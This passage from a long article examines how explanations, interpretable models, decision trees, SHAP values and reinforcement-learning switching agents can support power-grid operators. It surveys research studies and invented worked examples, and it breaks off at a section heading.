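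The team also decided that the assistant should give recommendations and contextual information only when the operator asks. She can compare the recommendations, apply one or propose her own solution. Waiting for a request avoids interrupting her when she is busy, but warnings that a measurement is missing or that the tool is outside its competence have to appear unprompted, because an operator who doesn't know about the problem won't know to ask.

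Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues don't say how many people attended the workshops or which comments came from grid operators. Some participants were experts on the work rather than operators. The team had not evaluated the final prototype with users when they wrote the paper. IRT SystemX, the institute that ran the project, has since reported transferring the technology to RTE. This shows the company was interested, but not that the explanations help its operators.

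### One busbar split, explained twice

An invented example illustrates how much the choice of explanation can matter. A substation has two busbars joined by a coupler. If line B failed, line A would carry 112% of its limit, so the grid is breaking the N-1 rule. A tool recommends opening the coupler, which would split the busbars and send power along other paths.

Suppose the tool explains this with post-hoc attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output:

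- wind output in the north: 41%
- present loading of line A: 27%
- outage of line D: 18%
- demand in the city: 14%

The operator learns from these weights which inputs influenced the recommendation most, and she can check them. If the wind reading hasn't changed for an hour, she has a reason to doubt the advice. But she can't tell from the weights whether the split will work. The 41% doesn't mean that wind causes 41% of the overload, or that less wind would remove it. She still has to run a study to see what happens to line A, and she has to think of alternatives herself.

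The tool could show her the results of such studies instead:

| Option | Line A if line B fails | Highest loading elsewhere after any single failure | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 112% | 83% | Breaks the N-1 rule |
| Open this coupler | 91% | 94%, on line C | Recommended: takes five minutes and needs no redispatch |
| Open the coupler at the next substation | 86% | 107%, on a transformer | Moves the overload to the transformer |
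| Reduce generation by 60 MW | 93% | 85%, on line C | Works, but takes 40 minutes and costs money |

The tool also recommends closing the coupler again when wind output in the north falls below 400 MW, provided a study then shows that line A would be below 95% if line B failed.

With this version, the operator can see what the grid should look like after the action and why the other options ranked lower. She can also disagree for a good reason, since reducing generation leaves more room on line C and she might consider that worth the cost. From the condition for reversal, she knows when the split is no longer needed, and she can pass that condition on to the next shift.

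The table doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose its figures are based on 500 MW of wind, and each extra 50 MW adds 3 percentage points to the loading of line C. If the wind reaches 650 MW, a failure would load line C to 103%, but the operator sees only 94%. She also can't tell from the table whether the grid model has the right switch positions, whether the tool works reliably while line D is out, or whether procedure allows the split. The input weights at least draw her attention to the wind reading and the outage.

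Some prototypes already resemble the table. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that ranks possible switching actions and lets the operator simulate each one before confirming it. One test grid in the paper has a theoretical upper limit of 2 to the power of 532 configurations, a number with 161 digits. No tool can compare them all, so a tool can explain only why the options it tested ranked as they did. An operator with a different idea needs to be able to enter it and see the same figures for it.

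### How much detail do operators want?

Operators probably differ in how much of this they want to see, though the evidence is indirect. Marot and colleagues write that some run many simulations to assess a situation, while others rely on their expertise. An operator who runs many simulations might want the whole table, but one who knows the substation well might want only the recommendation and the loading of line C. The paper describes how operators make decisions, but it doesn't report how much transparency they asked for or how common each style is.

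The same operator may also want different amounts of explanation at different times. Marot and colleagues advise keeping messages short, especially when the grid is under strain. Koster suggests showing a summary from which operators can open the underlying data and reasoning. With either approach, the designer has to choose what stays visible when operators have no time to look further, and a warning about invalid data deserves that space more than a list of input weights does.

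Giving operators the explanations they ask for won't necessarily improve their decisions. Marot and colleagues warn of "information bias", the tendency to seek information that makes no difference to what one does. Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a model's recommendations, even when the recommendations are wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study outside the grid field, with more than 1,500 participants, that found this effect.

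## Should a security-assessment model be readable, or explained afterwards?

Operators can't quickly check a prediction that the grid would stay stable after a fault, because they would need to run the slow dynamic simulation that the prediction replaces. Engineers can make such a prediction easier to judge by choosing a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, or by choosing an opaque model and calculating an explanation of each prediction afterwards.

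### Why engineers replace the simulation

A dynamic simulation solves differential equations in very small time steps. Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026) report in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* that one simulation of a small test grid with 68 busbars takes about 0.2 seconds. At that speed, a list of 9,000 failures like the one for the western North American grid would take one processor half an hour, and a real grid takes much longer to simulate. *Automatic Learning Applications to DSA* (dynamic security assessment) (Wehenkel, 1997) describes a French study with more than 11,000 variables in which scenarios took 11 hours each on average. Computers are far faster now, but Arowolo and colleagues still consider these simulations too slow for online use.

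Engineers therefore run the simulations in advance. They generate thousands of plausible grid states, simulate a fault in each, and label the state secure or insecure. They then fit a classifier, a model that predicts the label from quantities known before the fault, such as power flows and voltages. Arowolo and colleagues used 120,000 states for each of 22 faults, which took about 147 hours of processor time in total. The fitted classifier can assess a new state almost at once.

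The classifiers are fast, but engineers usually need a separate one for each fault, and a change in the grid's layout can make all of them unreliable.

### How a decision tree grows

A decision tree classifies a grid state through a sequence of threshold tests. Louis Wehenkel and his colleagues at the University of Liège first proposed trees for stability assessment in 1986 and developed the idea in papers such as *An artificial intelligence framework for on-line transient stability assessment of power systems* (Wehenkel, Van Cutsem and Ribbens-Pavella, 1989). They wanted to classify new states quickly and to find out which quantities drive stability.

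The program that builds the tree starts with all the simulated cases in one group. It tries many thresholds on every quantity, keeps the test that best separates secure from insecure cases, and repeats the process in each of the two new groups. To compare tests, it needs a measure of how mixed a group is, known as impurity. If *p* is the share of insecure cases, a common measure is Gini impurity:

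**Gini impurity = 2*p*(1 − *p*)**

It is 0 when all cases have the same label and 0.5 when the group is evenly mixed. Wehenkel and Pavella (1991), in *Decision Trees and Transient Stability of Electric Power Systems*, used entropy instead, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Entropy runs from 0 to 1 but works in much the same way.

Take an invented example with 100 simulated states, of which 40 are insecure. The impurity is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The program compares two possible first tests:

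| Test | Yes | No | Average impurity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the region exporting more than 900 MW? | 45 cases, 36 insecure | 55 cases, 4 insecure | 0.22 |
| Is line D out of service? | 20 cases, 12 insecure | 80 cases, 28 insecure | 0.46 |

The average takes account of the size of each group. The export test reduces impurity far more, so it goes at the top of the tree. After one more test in each group, the tree has four end points, called leaves:

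- **Export up to 900 MW, line D in service:** secure (all 49 cases were).
- **Export up to 900 MW, line D out:** insecure (4 of 6 cases were).
- **Export above 900 MW, fewer than three generators running at the local power station:** insecure (all 35 cases were).
- **Export above 900 MW, at least three generators running:** secure (9 of 10 cases were).

The first leaf reads like an ordinary operating limit of 900 MW on the export when line D is in service. An operator can also find a mistake in this tree, which classifies an export of 950 MW as secure but 850 MW as insecure when line D is out and three generators are running. She would not expect a higher export to make the grid safer, so she has a specific reason to ask for a simulation. The mistake comes from the second leaf, which has only six cases, too few to support another test.

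Trees fitted to a real grid can produce similar limits. In 1992 and 1993, Wehenkel's group studied the Canadian company Hydro-Québec's lines from James Bay to Montréal, where long distances make stability the main limit on power transfer. Operators already used tables of stability limits, and the project examined whether machine learning could improve on the manual method of producing them. In one part of the resulting tree, the limit depends on how many devices are supporting the voltage. With 12 in service, three successive tests give limits of 7,711, 8,236 and 8,761 MW, and the tree classifies every state above 8,761 MW as unstable.

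Wehenkel and his colleagues took their stable and unstable labels from Hydro-Québec's tables to save months of simulation. The tree's accuracy therefore measures how well it reproduced those tables, which were imperfect. While checking the data, the researchers found 30 states with wrong limits because someone had miscopied the tables.

A readable rule can still be unreliable. Wehenkel and Pavella show a decision tree for one fault that uses two thresholds, 763 MW at one generator and 920 MW at another. An operator could memorise it, but a state it classified as stable had a 13% chance of being unstable.

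### What happens when the tree has hundreds of leaves

Engineers can add tests to reduce such errors, but this makes the tree harder to use. Suppose they build a tree with 300 leaves from 3,000 cases. Even if the tree is balanced, a state passes through eight or nine tests before it reaches a leaf. The operator can read the tests on that path, but she can no longer keep the whole tree in mind or easily notice contradictions like the one with line D.

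She also loses the simple operating limit. If she lowers the export below one threshold, the state moves to another branch with different tests and may end up in another insecure leaf. She needs software to search the tree for a secure state.

The leaves also become less reliable, because each contains only ten cases on average. Even if all ten were secure, the true share of insecure states in that leaf could be as high as 31%, by the same calculation that gave 37% for eight operators. Wehenkel and Pavella found that trees with many tiny leaves generally do badly on new states. They therefore stopped splitting a group when it was nearly pure, or when a statistical test showed that the improvement from another split could be due to chance.

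Some trees are large because each test uses only one quantity. Wehenkel gives the example of a generator whose stability depends on its active power, which delivers energy, and its reactive power, which affects voltage. On a chart of the two, the boundary between secure and insecure states slopes. Tests on one quantity at a time can only follow the slope in steps, so the tree needed 18 tests. When tests could combine the two quantities, six were enough. However, an operator would find a test such as "active power minus 0.22 times reactive power is above 1,101 MW" harder to apply than a plain limit on active power.

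Readability also depends on the number of trees. If engineers fit one for each fault, an operator may have hundreds of small trees, each easy to read by itself. Cremer, Konstantelos and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Derived Disjunctive Rules for Secure Power System Operation*, instead used one tree that predicts whether a state is acceptable for every fault on the list. They cite earlier work in which a single tree cut the number of leaves by roughly 80%. However, the single tree's answer doesn't show the operator which fault is the problem.

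### Dividing a prediction into shares

If engineers choose an opaque model, they can use SHAP, a widely used form of post-hoc attribution, to explain its answers. The name stands for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its members. The share of input *j* is:

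**φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]**

*M* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that doesn't include *j*, and *v(S)* is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. For every possible *S*, the formula calculates how much the expected output changes when *j* also becomes known, then takes a weighted average of those changes. With two inputs, there are only two changes to average, each with a weight of one half.

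Suppose a model receives a region's power export and its wind output, each of which is high half the time. It predicts a 50% risk of instability when the export is high and 10% when it is low, regardless of the wind output, so its average prediction is 30%. But strong wind usually leads to a high export, so the two inputs match (both high or both low) in 90% of cases. When both are high, the predicted risk is 20 percentage points above average, and SHAP has to divide that difference between the two inputs.

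To do this, engineers must decide what to assume about the export when only the wind is known. If they keep the correlation, strong wind implies a 90% chance of high export, so the expected risk is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. If they instead ignore the correlation and assume the export is still equally likely to be high or low, the expected risk stays at 30%.

| | Correlation kept | Correlation broken |
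|---|---|---|
| Expected risk, neither input known | 30% | 30% |
| Expected risk, only export known | 50% | 50% |
| Expected risk, only wind known | 46% | 30% |
| Expected risk, both known | 50% | 50% |
| Share of export | ½(50 − 30) + ½(50 − 46) = 12 points | ½(50 − 30) + ½(50 − 30) = 20 points |
| Share of wind | ½(46 − 30) + ½(50 − 50) = 8 points | ½(30 − 30) + ½(50 − 50) = 0 points |

The wind's share is 40% in one calculation and zero in the other, although the model and the grid state are the same. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should break the correlation between them. *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI* (2021) does this to measure each input's effect within a model of grid frequency. But this approach requires evaluating the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as strong wind with a low export, and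 on which it has had little training.

Such correlations are common on a power grid because wind output, line flows and voltages depend on one another. An operator who sees a list of shares therefore needs to know how the software treated the correlations, or she may wrongly conclude that wind doesn't matter.

SHAP values can reflect real grid physics. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (2022) used them to recover known factors for how much the flow on a line changes when a power station puts more power into the grid. That is a useful check, but the factors describe a proportional relationship, and a stability boundary is usually more complicated. SHAP values can also change a lot when the inputs change only slightly. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports this problem for its neural network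 for energy data, but not for its fault-detection models, whose values were stable. If the main reason given for a warning changed from one minute to the next, an operator might think that the grid had changed.

### What an operator can act on

Even a correct and steady share doesn't give the operator an operating limit. In the example, the operator learns that the high export added 12 or 20 points to the predicted risk, but not how many megawatts to cut.

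Putting SHAP values in better units helps only partly. *Using SHAP Values and Machine Learning to Understand Trends* (Hamilton and Papadopoulos, 2023) explains models that predict the critical clearing time, the longest that a short circuit can last before generators fall out of step with each other. There is one model for each busbar of a 39-busbar test grid, and the SHAP values are in seconds. An operator might learn that a generator's heavy loading takes 0.05 seconds off the predicted time, which she can compare with the speed of the protection equipment. She still doesn't know how far to reduce the generator's output. A SHAP value of zero doesn't mark the limit, because it means only that the input neither raises nor lowers the prediction relative to the average.

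Engineers can compare SHAP values across many grid states to see how an input's effect changes as the input rises. Hamilton and Papadopoulos propose using such trends for planning and operating decisions. The trends could help engineers write a limit before a shift, but they don't replace the limit during the shift.

A counterfactual explanation is closer to what the operator needs. It gives the smallest change to the inputs that would turn the model's answer from insecure to secure. In the small tree above, suppose the export is 940 MW, line D is in service and two generators are running. One counterfactual is to reduce the export by 40 MW, and another is to start a third generator. Software can also search for such changes in an opaque model by altering the inputs until the answer changes.

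The smallest calculated change may be impossible to make, because an operator can't make the wind blow harder and a generator may take too long to start. *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) therefore looks for several different changes that stay close to the present state and alter few inputs. It aims to restore feasible operation rather than explain a stability classifier, but operators would need the same kinds of changes from a stability tool. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) works out what demand would have led the scheduling software to run a particular generator, which is more useful to the generator's owner than to an operator worried about a fault.

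Counterfactuals have a more serious weakness, which *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) describes for models in general. The smallest sufficient change always ends right at the model's boundary, so if the export then rises by 1 MW, or the boundary is slightly wrong, the grid is insecure again.

Cremer and colleagues found the same problem when they put tree rules into software that looks for the cheapest way to run the grid. The cheapest solution tends to lie at a corner of the region that the rules allow. In their example, two of the 26 states in a region are wrongly classified as acceptable, an error rate of 7.7%. But one of the two lies at a corner, and if the software chooses it, the error rate for the chosen state is 100%. They therefore tightened the rules by a safety margin, which they chose by testing different margins in advance.

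An operator could treat a counterfactual in the same way. If the tool indicates a cut of 40 MW, she might plan for 60 MW and ask for a simulation of that one state and fault, which is much quicker than simulating the whole list.

### How many insecure cases do the models miss?

A useful explanation cannot make up for a model that misses too many dangerous states. In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of secure cases classified correctly and the percentage of insecure cases classified correctly, so a large number of easy secure cases cannot hide errors on the insecure ones. For the three trees, the table gives ordinary accuracy instead.

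| Model and grid | Accuracy | Insecure cases missed | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wehenkel: tree with one quantity per test, one generator | 97.7% | 15 of 581 (2.6%) | 18 tests |
| Wehenkel: tree with combined quantities, same generator | 99.9% | 0 of 581 | 6 tests |
| Wehenkel: tree for Hydro-Québec | About 96% | 53 of 1,693 (3.1%) | 57 tests |
| Arowolo and colleagues: neural network trained separately for each fault, 68 busbars | 97.8% (balanced) | 2.1% | No tree |
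| Arowolo and colleagues: foundation model applied to each fault separately, same grid | 97.7% (balanced) | 3.6% | No tree |
| Arowolo and colleagues: foundation model applied to all 22 faults together, same grid | 93.5% (balanced) | 9.9% | No tree |

The foundation model is a neural network pretrained on 100 million artificial datasets. It uses labelled grid cases as examples when it makes a prediction, so engineers don't have to retrain it. In the last row it had 1,200 examples per fault, compared with 12,000 in the two rows above.

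We can't tell from these figures whether trees or neural networks are more accurate, because the grids and faults differ. Wehenkel's two examples are more informative because each tests both methods on the same data. For the single generator, the tree with combined quantities was slightly more accurate, with an error rate of 0.1% against a neural network's 0.25%. For Hydro-Québec, a neural network reduced the error rate from the tree's 4.3% to 2.4%. Of the 53 unstable cases the tree missed there, 23 were only marginally unstable and 30 were clearly unstable.

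Arowolo and colleagues also included decision trees among the six kinds of model they compared with the foundation model. The trees could have up to 20 levels of tests, far more than anyone could take in at a glance. The foundation model still had a higher balanced accuracy than all six with up to 1,200 training cases per fault, but its advantage over the best of them disappeared with 12,000.

Averages across the 22 faults hide the results for the hardest ones. For one fault, only 1% of the simulated states were insecure, so a model that called every state secure would be 99% accurate but miss every insecure state. The foundation model, applied to all the faults together, caught 58.9% of the insecure states for that fault, compared with 3.1% for an older method of assessing many faults at once.

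Other recent opaque models miss a similar share. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) tested a model on two grids, where it missed about 12% of the cases in which generators fell out of step. A transmission company would need such figures for each important fault to decide whether a model is good enough, however clear its explanations are.

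### Rudin's argument and the reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it, because if it were, it could replace the model. People may therefore get a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how the model produced its answer. She also disputed that readable models must be less accurate. She wrote that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, careful work on the data often produces a simple model that does about as well as a complex one.

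This argument suits grid data, because operators understand what flows, voltages and generator outputs mean. The single-generator example also supports it, because the tree became smaller and more accurate once Wehenkel's group allowed tests that better matched the physics.

Some researchers have tried to combine the benefits of both kinds of model, and their work illustrates Rudin's concern. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) trains a neural network so that a fairly shallow tree can imitate it. Training penalizes the network according to the average depth of such a tree. Growing a tree doesn't give the smooth function that training requires, so a second model estimates the depth. The operator then gets a prediction from the network and the reasoning from the tree. If the two agree in 95% of cases, then in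 the other 5% the reasoning supports a different answer from the one the network predicted. The operator should at least see a warning when they disagree.

The reply to Rudin is that missing an insecure state can lead to a blackout, so accuracy on those states matters more than readability. Hamilton and Papadopoulos don't address her paper, but they argue similarly for opaque models. They want to reduce the largest errors as well as the average error, because a badly overestimated stability limit could affect the whole system. They write that reducing both requires an opaque model, but they recommend starting with simple models and adding complexity only until the accuracy is sufficient. The Hydro-Québec results support the reply, since the neural network made little more than half as many errors as a tree that was already too large to understand easily.

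Whether a readable model is worth some loss of accuracy depends partly on how many of its errors operators catch by reading it. Suppose a decision tree misses 30 of every 1,000 insecure states and an opaque model misses 20. If operators caught a third of the tree's misses by reading its rules, and none of the opaque model's, either model would leave 20 insecure states unnoticed. The opaque model would be safer if operators caught fewer of the tree's misses, or if a SHAP or counterfactual explanation helped them catch some of the opaque model's.

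None of the experiments described here tested trees, SHAP values or counterfactuals on operators, so they didn't measure those catch rates. They compared the models with simulations or, for Hydro-Québec, with existing limit tables. The review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) calls for experts to check in practice that explanations are meaningful and that people can act on them.

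## Why are operators wary of switching actions proposed by learning agents?

Operators can test a proposed switching action with an ordinary study, which makes the proposal easier to check than a stability prediction. Engineers still expect operators to hesitate when the proposal comes from a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns which actions to take by trial and reward in a simulator. The reasons for this wariness are mostly inferred from how operators normally work and how the agents behave in simulations, because no operator judged the agent's proposals in any of the experiments with learning agents described below.

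### Relieving a line at no fuel cost

In a hypothetical substation, two generators each produce 100 MW, and two lines carry the power to a city. Line 1 can carry 120 MW. Line 2 can carry 200 MW, but it is longer and opposes the flow twice as strongly, so it takes only half as much power as line 1. When the coupler is closed, both generators and both lines are connected, and line 1 is overloaded. The operator then opens the coupler, which leaves generator 1 and line 1 on one busbar and generator 2 and line 2 on the other.

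| | Coupler closed | Coupler open |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 133 MW (111% of its limit) | 100 MW (83%) |
| Line 2 | 67 MW (33%) | 100 MW (50%) |
| If line 1 fails | Line 2 carries all 200 MW, exactly its limit | Generator 1 is cut off and the city loses 100 MW |

Neither generator changes its output, so the relief uses no extra fuel. With redispatch, the operator would have to cut 20 MW here and pay a power station nearer the city to replace it. But the split removes the backup for line 1. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), who include engineers from the transmission companies 50Hertz and TenneT, write in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* that grids withstand disturbances better with all couplers closed. An operator therefore has good reason to prefer the normal layout, even when a split would save money.

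Finding the best split is harder than checking one because there are so many to compare. The TenneT operator whom Koster observed tried two, but a substation with seven elements and two busbars can be arranged in 128 ways, half of which are mirror images of the others. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) counts 55 usable arrangements for such a substation after excluding those that would cut off a generator or a load. Three substations of this size together have more than 166,000 combinations. In larger test grids, a single substation can have over 65,000 arrangements, and trying them all would take 18 hours at one second per study.

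### How an agent learns in Grid2Op

Most researchers train their agents in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE. van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. Every simulated five minutes, the agent receives the state of the grid, including line flows, generation, demand and switch positions. It chooses an action, which can be to do nothing. Grid2Op calculates the new power flows and returns the next state with a number, the reward. Over many simulated weeks, training changes the agent's neural network to favour actions that lead to a high total:

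**Total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …**

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward one hour later still counts for 89% of its value, so the agent can learn actions that only help later.

By default, the agent can change one substation and one line per step, then must wait before changing the same equipment again. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and the run ends if any generator or load is cut off. The standard rules don't require N-1 security, although some versions include an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning. An agent trained without an opponent could learn to use the split in the example freely, because line 1 would never fail.

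### Why the actions can look strange

An agent doesn't share operators' habits, so it may change the layout of a substation they rarely touch. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang argue in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) that such unconventional layouts are often necessary in extreme situations. But an earlier agent described by van der Sar and colleagues got through 96.5% of its week-long scenarios on a 14-substation grid with only a few layouts, which operators could learn because they were all at the same three substations.

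Plans with several steps are harder to judge than single actions. Suppose an agent's first action lowers a line's loading only from 108% to 104% and raises a neighbour's from 70% to 90%. A second action, five minutes later, brings the first line down to 88%. An operator who studies only the first action will reasonably reject it. Even if she sees the whole plan, she has to consider what happens if a line fails or the forecast changes halfway through, and whether she could still undo the steps already taken.

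Other odd actions result from what the reward leaves out. In RL2Grid, which Marchesini and colleagues designed with transmission companies, the reward is a weighted sum of three parts: keeping the grid running, avoiding overloads and disconnections, and limiting the cost of redispatch and energy losses. It includes no penalty for switching, so two plans with the same flows and costs earn the same reward even if one requires more operations. Engineers still disagree about how often equipment can be switched without wearing it out. The reward also omits how easily an operator could reverse a plan and how many telephone calls would be needed to carry it out. Grid2Op's waiting times limit repeated switching but don't lead the agent to favor simple plans.

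Some proposals would be impossible in a real substation. Marchesini and colleagues point out that the simulator lets agents connect any element to any busbar, but operators can't make all of those connections. Agents also often fail on larger grids. On the easiest action sets in RL2Grid, the best of the standard agents kept a 14-substation grid running for 99% of a simulated month, but none managed more than 29% on the larger grids.

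### The 2021 competition in raising alarms

If agents sometimes fail, operators need to know when to take over. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a summer 2021 competition with 100 participants that tested whether agents could raise an alarm before they failed. Each agent ran a simulated grid of 36 substations through 24 week-long scenarios. About once a day, an opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. The agent could change the grid's layout or generation. When it had low confidence in its actions, it was supposed to raise an alarm and name one of three areas of the grid.

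The designers represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. An agent that had used all its points therefore had to wait 16 hours to raise another alarm.

An agent got an alarm score of 100 for a scenario without a blackout and −200 for a blackout without a useful alarm. An alarm was useful only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, ideally 35 minutes before, so that an operator would have time for a study. Its score was:

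**100 × [1 − ((minutes of warning − 35) / 25)²] × *F***

*F* was 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. (Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but their scores for individual scenarios match it only when the square is included.) A warning 20 minutes ahead for the wrong area earned about 43 points. The alarm score made up 30% of the final score. The other 70% was the operating score, which reflected how well and how cheaply the agent ran the grid.

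| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Scenarios without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a useful alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winning agent used a neural network to predict the effect of up to four successive actions, then simulated the most promising sequences. It raised an alarm only if none removed the overload. The runner-up reacted faster to overloads and so used up its budget more often.

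The alarms were poor at showing where to look. The two agents raised nine useful alarms between them, but judging by the scores for individual scenarios, only one named the right area. Random guesses would have got about three right. Some alarms came at a good time only because the agent had no budget left to send a later one.

Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two other agents, both of which failed in all 24 month-long scenarios. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave a useful warning of 14 failures by an agent that did nothing, but only 10 by a more capable agent that simulated its actions. Adding simulated line failures to the rule raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The capable agent could resolve some overloads, so alarms about them wasted the alarm budget, and its remaining failures had more complicated causes. Improving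 an agent may therefore make its failures harder to predict.

No human received an alarm, studied the grid or took over during the competition. The budget stood in for the operator. A false alarm used as much of the budget as a useful one, but a real operator might start ignoring an agent after several false alarms. The competition therefore tested how well agents could predict their own failures with a limited number of warnings, but not whether operators would trust them. Marot and colleagues concluded that the two best agents weren't yet trustworthy enough.

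### Showing consequences and trade-offs

Another remedy is to show operators what a plan would do. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) does this with a version of the AlphaZero assistant described earlier. The assistant makes suggestions in under three seconds and shows whether the grid would meet the N-1 rule after each one. Showing these results doesn't worsen the agent's performance, but checking them takes the operator's time. In earlier simulations, the agent combined with redispatch had a survival rate of 82%, against 75% for redispatch alone, and cut redispatch costs by 60%.

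Fuxjäger and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the forecast by making switching plans for one forecast and then changing the wind output. In two tests they changed all wind output by 10%, and in two others they raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, with potentially disastrous overloads. The researchers were considering adding such tests to the assistant.

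Fuxjäger and colleagues also added a setting that lets operators choose between switching and redispatch. They tested it on about 245 simulated days with congestion:

| Setting | Congestion left, compared with doing nothing | Switching, compared with switching only | Redispatch, compared with redispatch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (redispatch only) | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.82% | 95.71% |
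| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.59% | 20.38% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.61% | 3.35% |
| 1 (switching only) | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

An operator who dislikes frequent switching could choose 0.25 and still remove nearly all the congestion, but this would reduce redispatch by only about 4%. Choosing 0.5 would reduce it by about 80% but require far more switching.

Researchers can also train an agent on several objectives. Lautenbacher and colleagues rewarded agents separately for keeping line loading low, staying close to the normal layout and switching rarely. By weighting these rewards differently, they produced a set of agents for operators to choose from. With moderately frequent line failures, the selected multi-objective agents kept the grid running 97.7% of the time, compared with 58.6% for agents trained only on line loading. With no failures, the figures were 94.8% and 82.7%.

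These results suggest that taking switching into account can improve performance, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers picked the best multi-objective agent from each set by how long it kept the grid running, which was also the measure they used for the comparison. They also used only two test scenarios and a grid with only five substations.

Zetto and colleagues got the opposite result on a 14-substation grid. Their agent survived 7,937 of 8,064 steps when its reward depended only on keeping the grid running, but 4,484 when the reward also covered cost, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the normal layout. Adding operators' concerns to a reward can therefore make an agent worse at keeping the grid running if the weights are wrong. Because the second reward combined several objectives, it is unclear how much of the loss came from the preference for the normal layout.

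### Familiar actions and imitation

A simpler approach is to limit the agent to actions that operators already know. Zetto and colleagues compared action sets of different sizes. Their agent learned fastest and most steadily with 203 actions, and a strict selection of 82 didn't produce the best results. They think the smaller set lacked layouts that the agent needed during severe congestion. However, they selected the actions by technical criteria, so the comparison doesn't measure how much limiting the agent to familiar actions would hurt its performance.

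Marchesini and colleagues tested a related rule, based on what operators normally do, that returns the grid to its original layout step by step once all lines are below 95% of their limits. Compared with leaving the layout alone at those times, the rule reduced survival on the 14-substation grid from 99% to 97% of the month for one common type of agent, and from 56% to 16% for another. On a 36-substation grid with random outages, it raised the first agent's survival from 17% to 29%. Returning to a familiar layout may therefore help on larger grids, though neither result is good enough for real use.

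Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's choices. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) used a program as the expert instead of a human operator. The program simulates every available action and picks the one that leaves the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line. The model learned from the scores of all the actions, not only the expert's choice. If three actions would leave the highest loading at 85%, 86% and 95%, their training weights would be about 73%, 27% and almost zero, so the model learns that the second action is also reasonable.

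In the tests, doing nothing scored 0 and completing every scenario scored 80. The expert program scored 37.9, and models that copied only its top choice scored 37.5 and 38.3. The best model trained on all the program's action scores reached 43.8, or 44.4 when it also checked its top ten actions against possible line failures. Reinforcement-learning agents scored between 37.1 and 41.8. Imitation therefore did not reduce performance here, but it gave operators no particular reason to find the actions familiar.

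Imitation might make the actions more predictable in another way. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) reports that models trained on rule-based programs were biased towards actions those programs chose often. The researchers suggest that these actions may also be more robust, because they work in many grid states. Operators would see these actions often enough to learn when they help. To copy human judgement, researchers would need records of what operators did and which options they rejected.

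### Predicting when an agent will fail

A separate model can monitor an agent and warn of failure without changing its actions. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected about 40,000 failures from two switching agents and one that did nothing. Their best model was 87% accurate at predicting whether a state would lead to failure, and 82% accurate when it also had to predict whether failure was 5, 15 or 25 minutes away. It was weakest at 25 minutes, when a warning would be most useful. On average, it gave states 25 minutes from failure a 38% probability of survival.

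Half the states in the test data led to failure, but failures would be much rarer in practice. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 heavily loaded states lead to failure and the model classifies 87% of each kind correctly. It would catch about nine failures and raise about 129 false alarms, so only one alarm in 16 would be real. The false alarms wouldn't affect the agent's performance, but the operator would soon lose patience with them.

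Lehna and colleagues also found apparent support for operators' preference for the normal layout. About 60% of the switching agents' failures belonged to a group in which many substations had been changed, compared with 10% of the failures of the agent that did nothing. But agents switch most when the grid is already in trouble, so the changes may be a sign of the trouble rather than its cause. The two switching agents also failed less often overall, about 11,700 and 11,500 times, compared with 16,500 for the agent that did nothing.

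### What developers expect and what operators have tried

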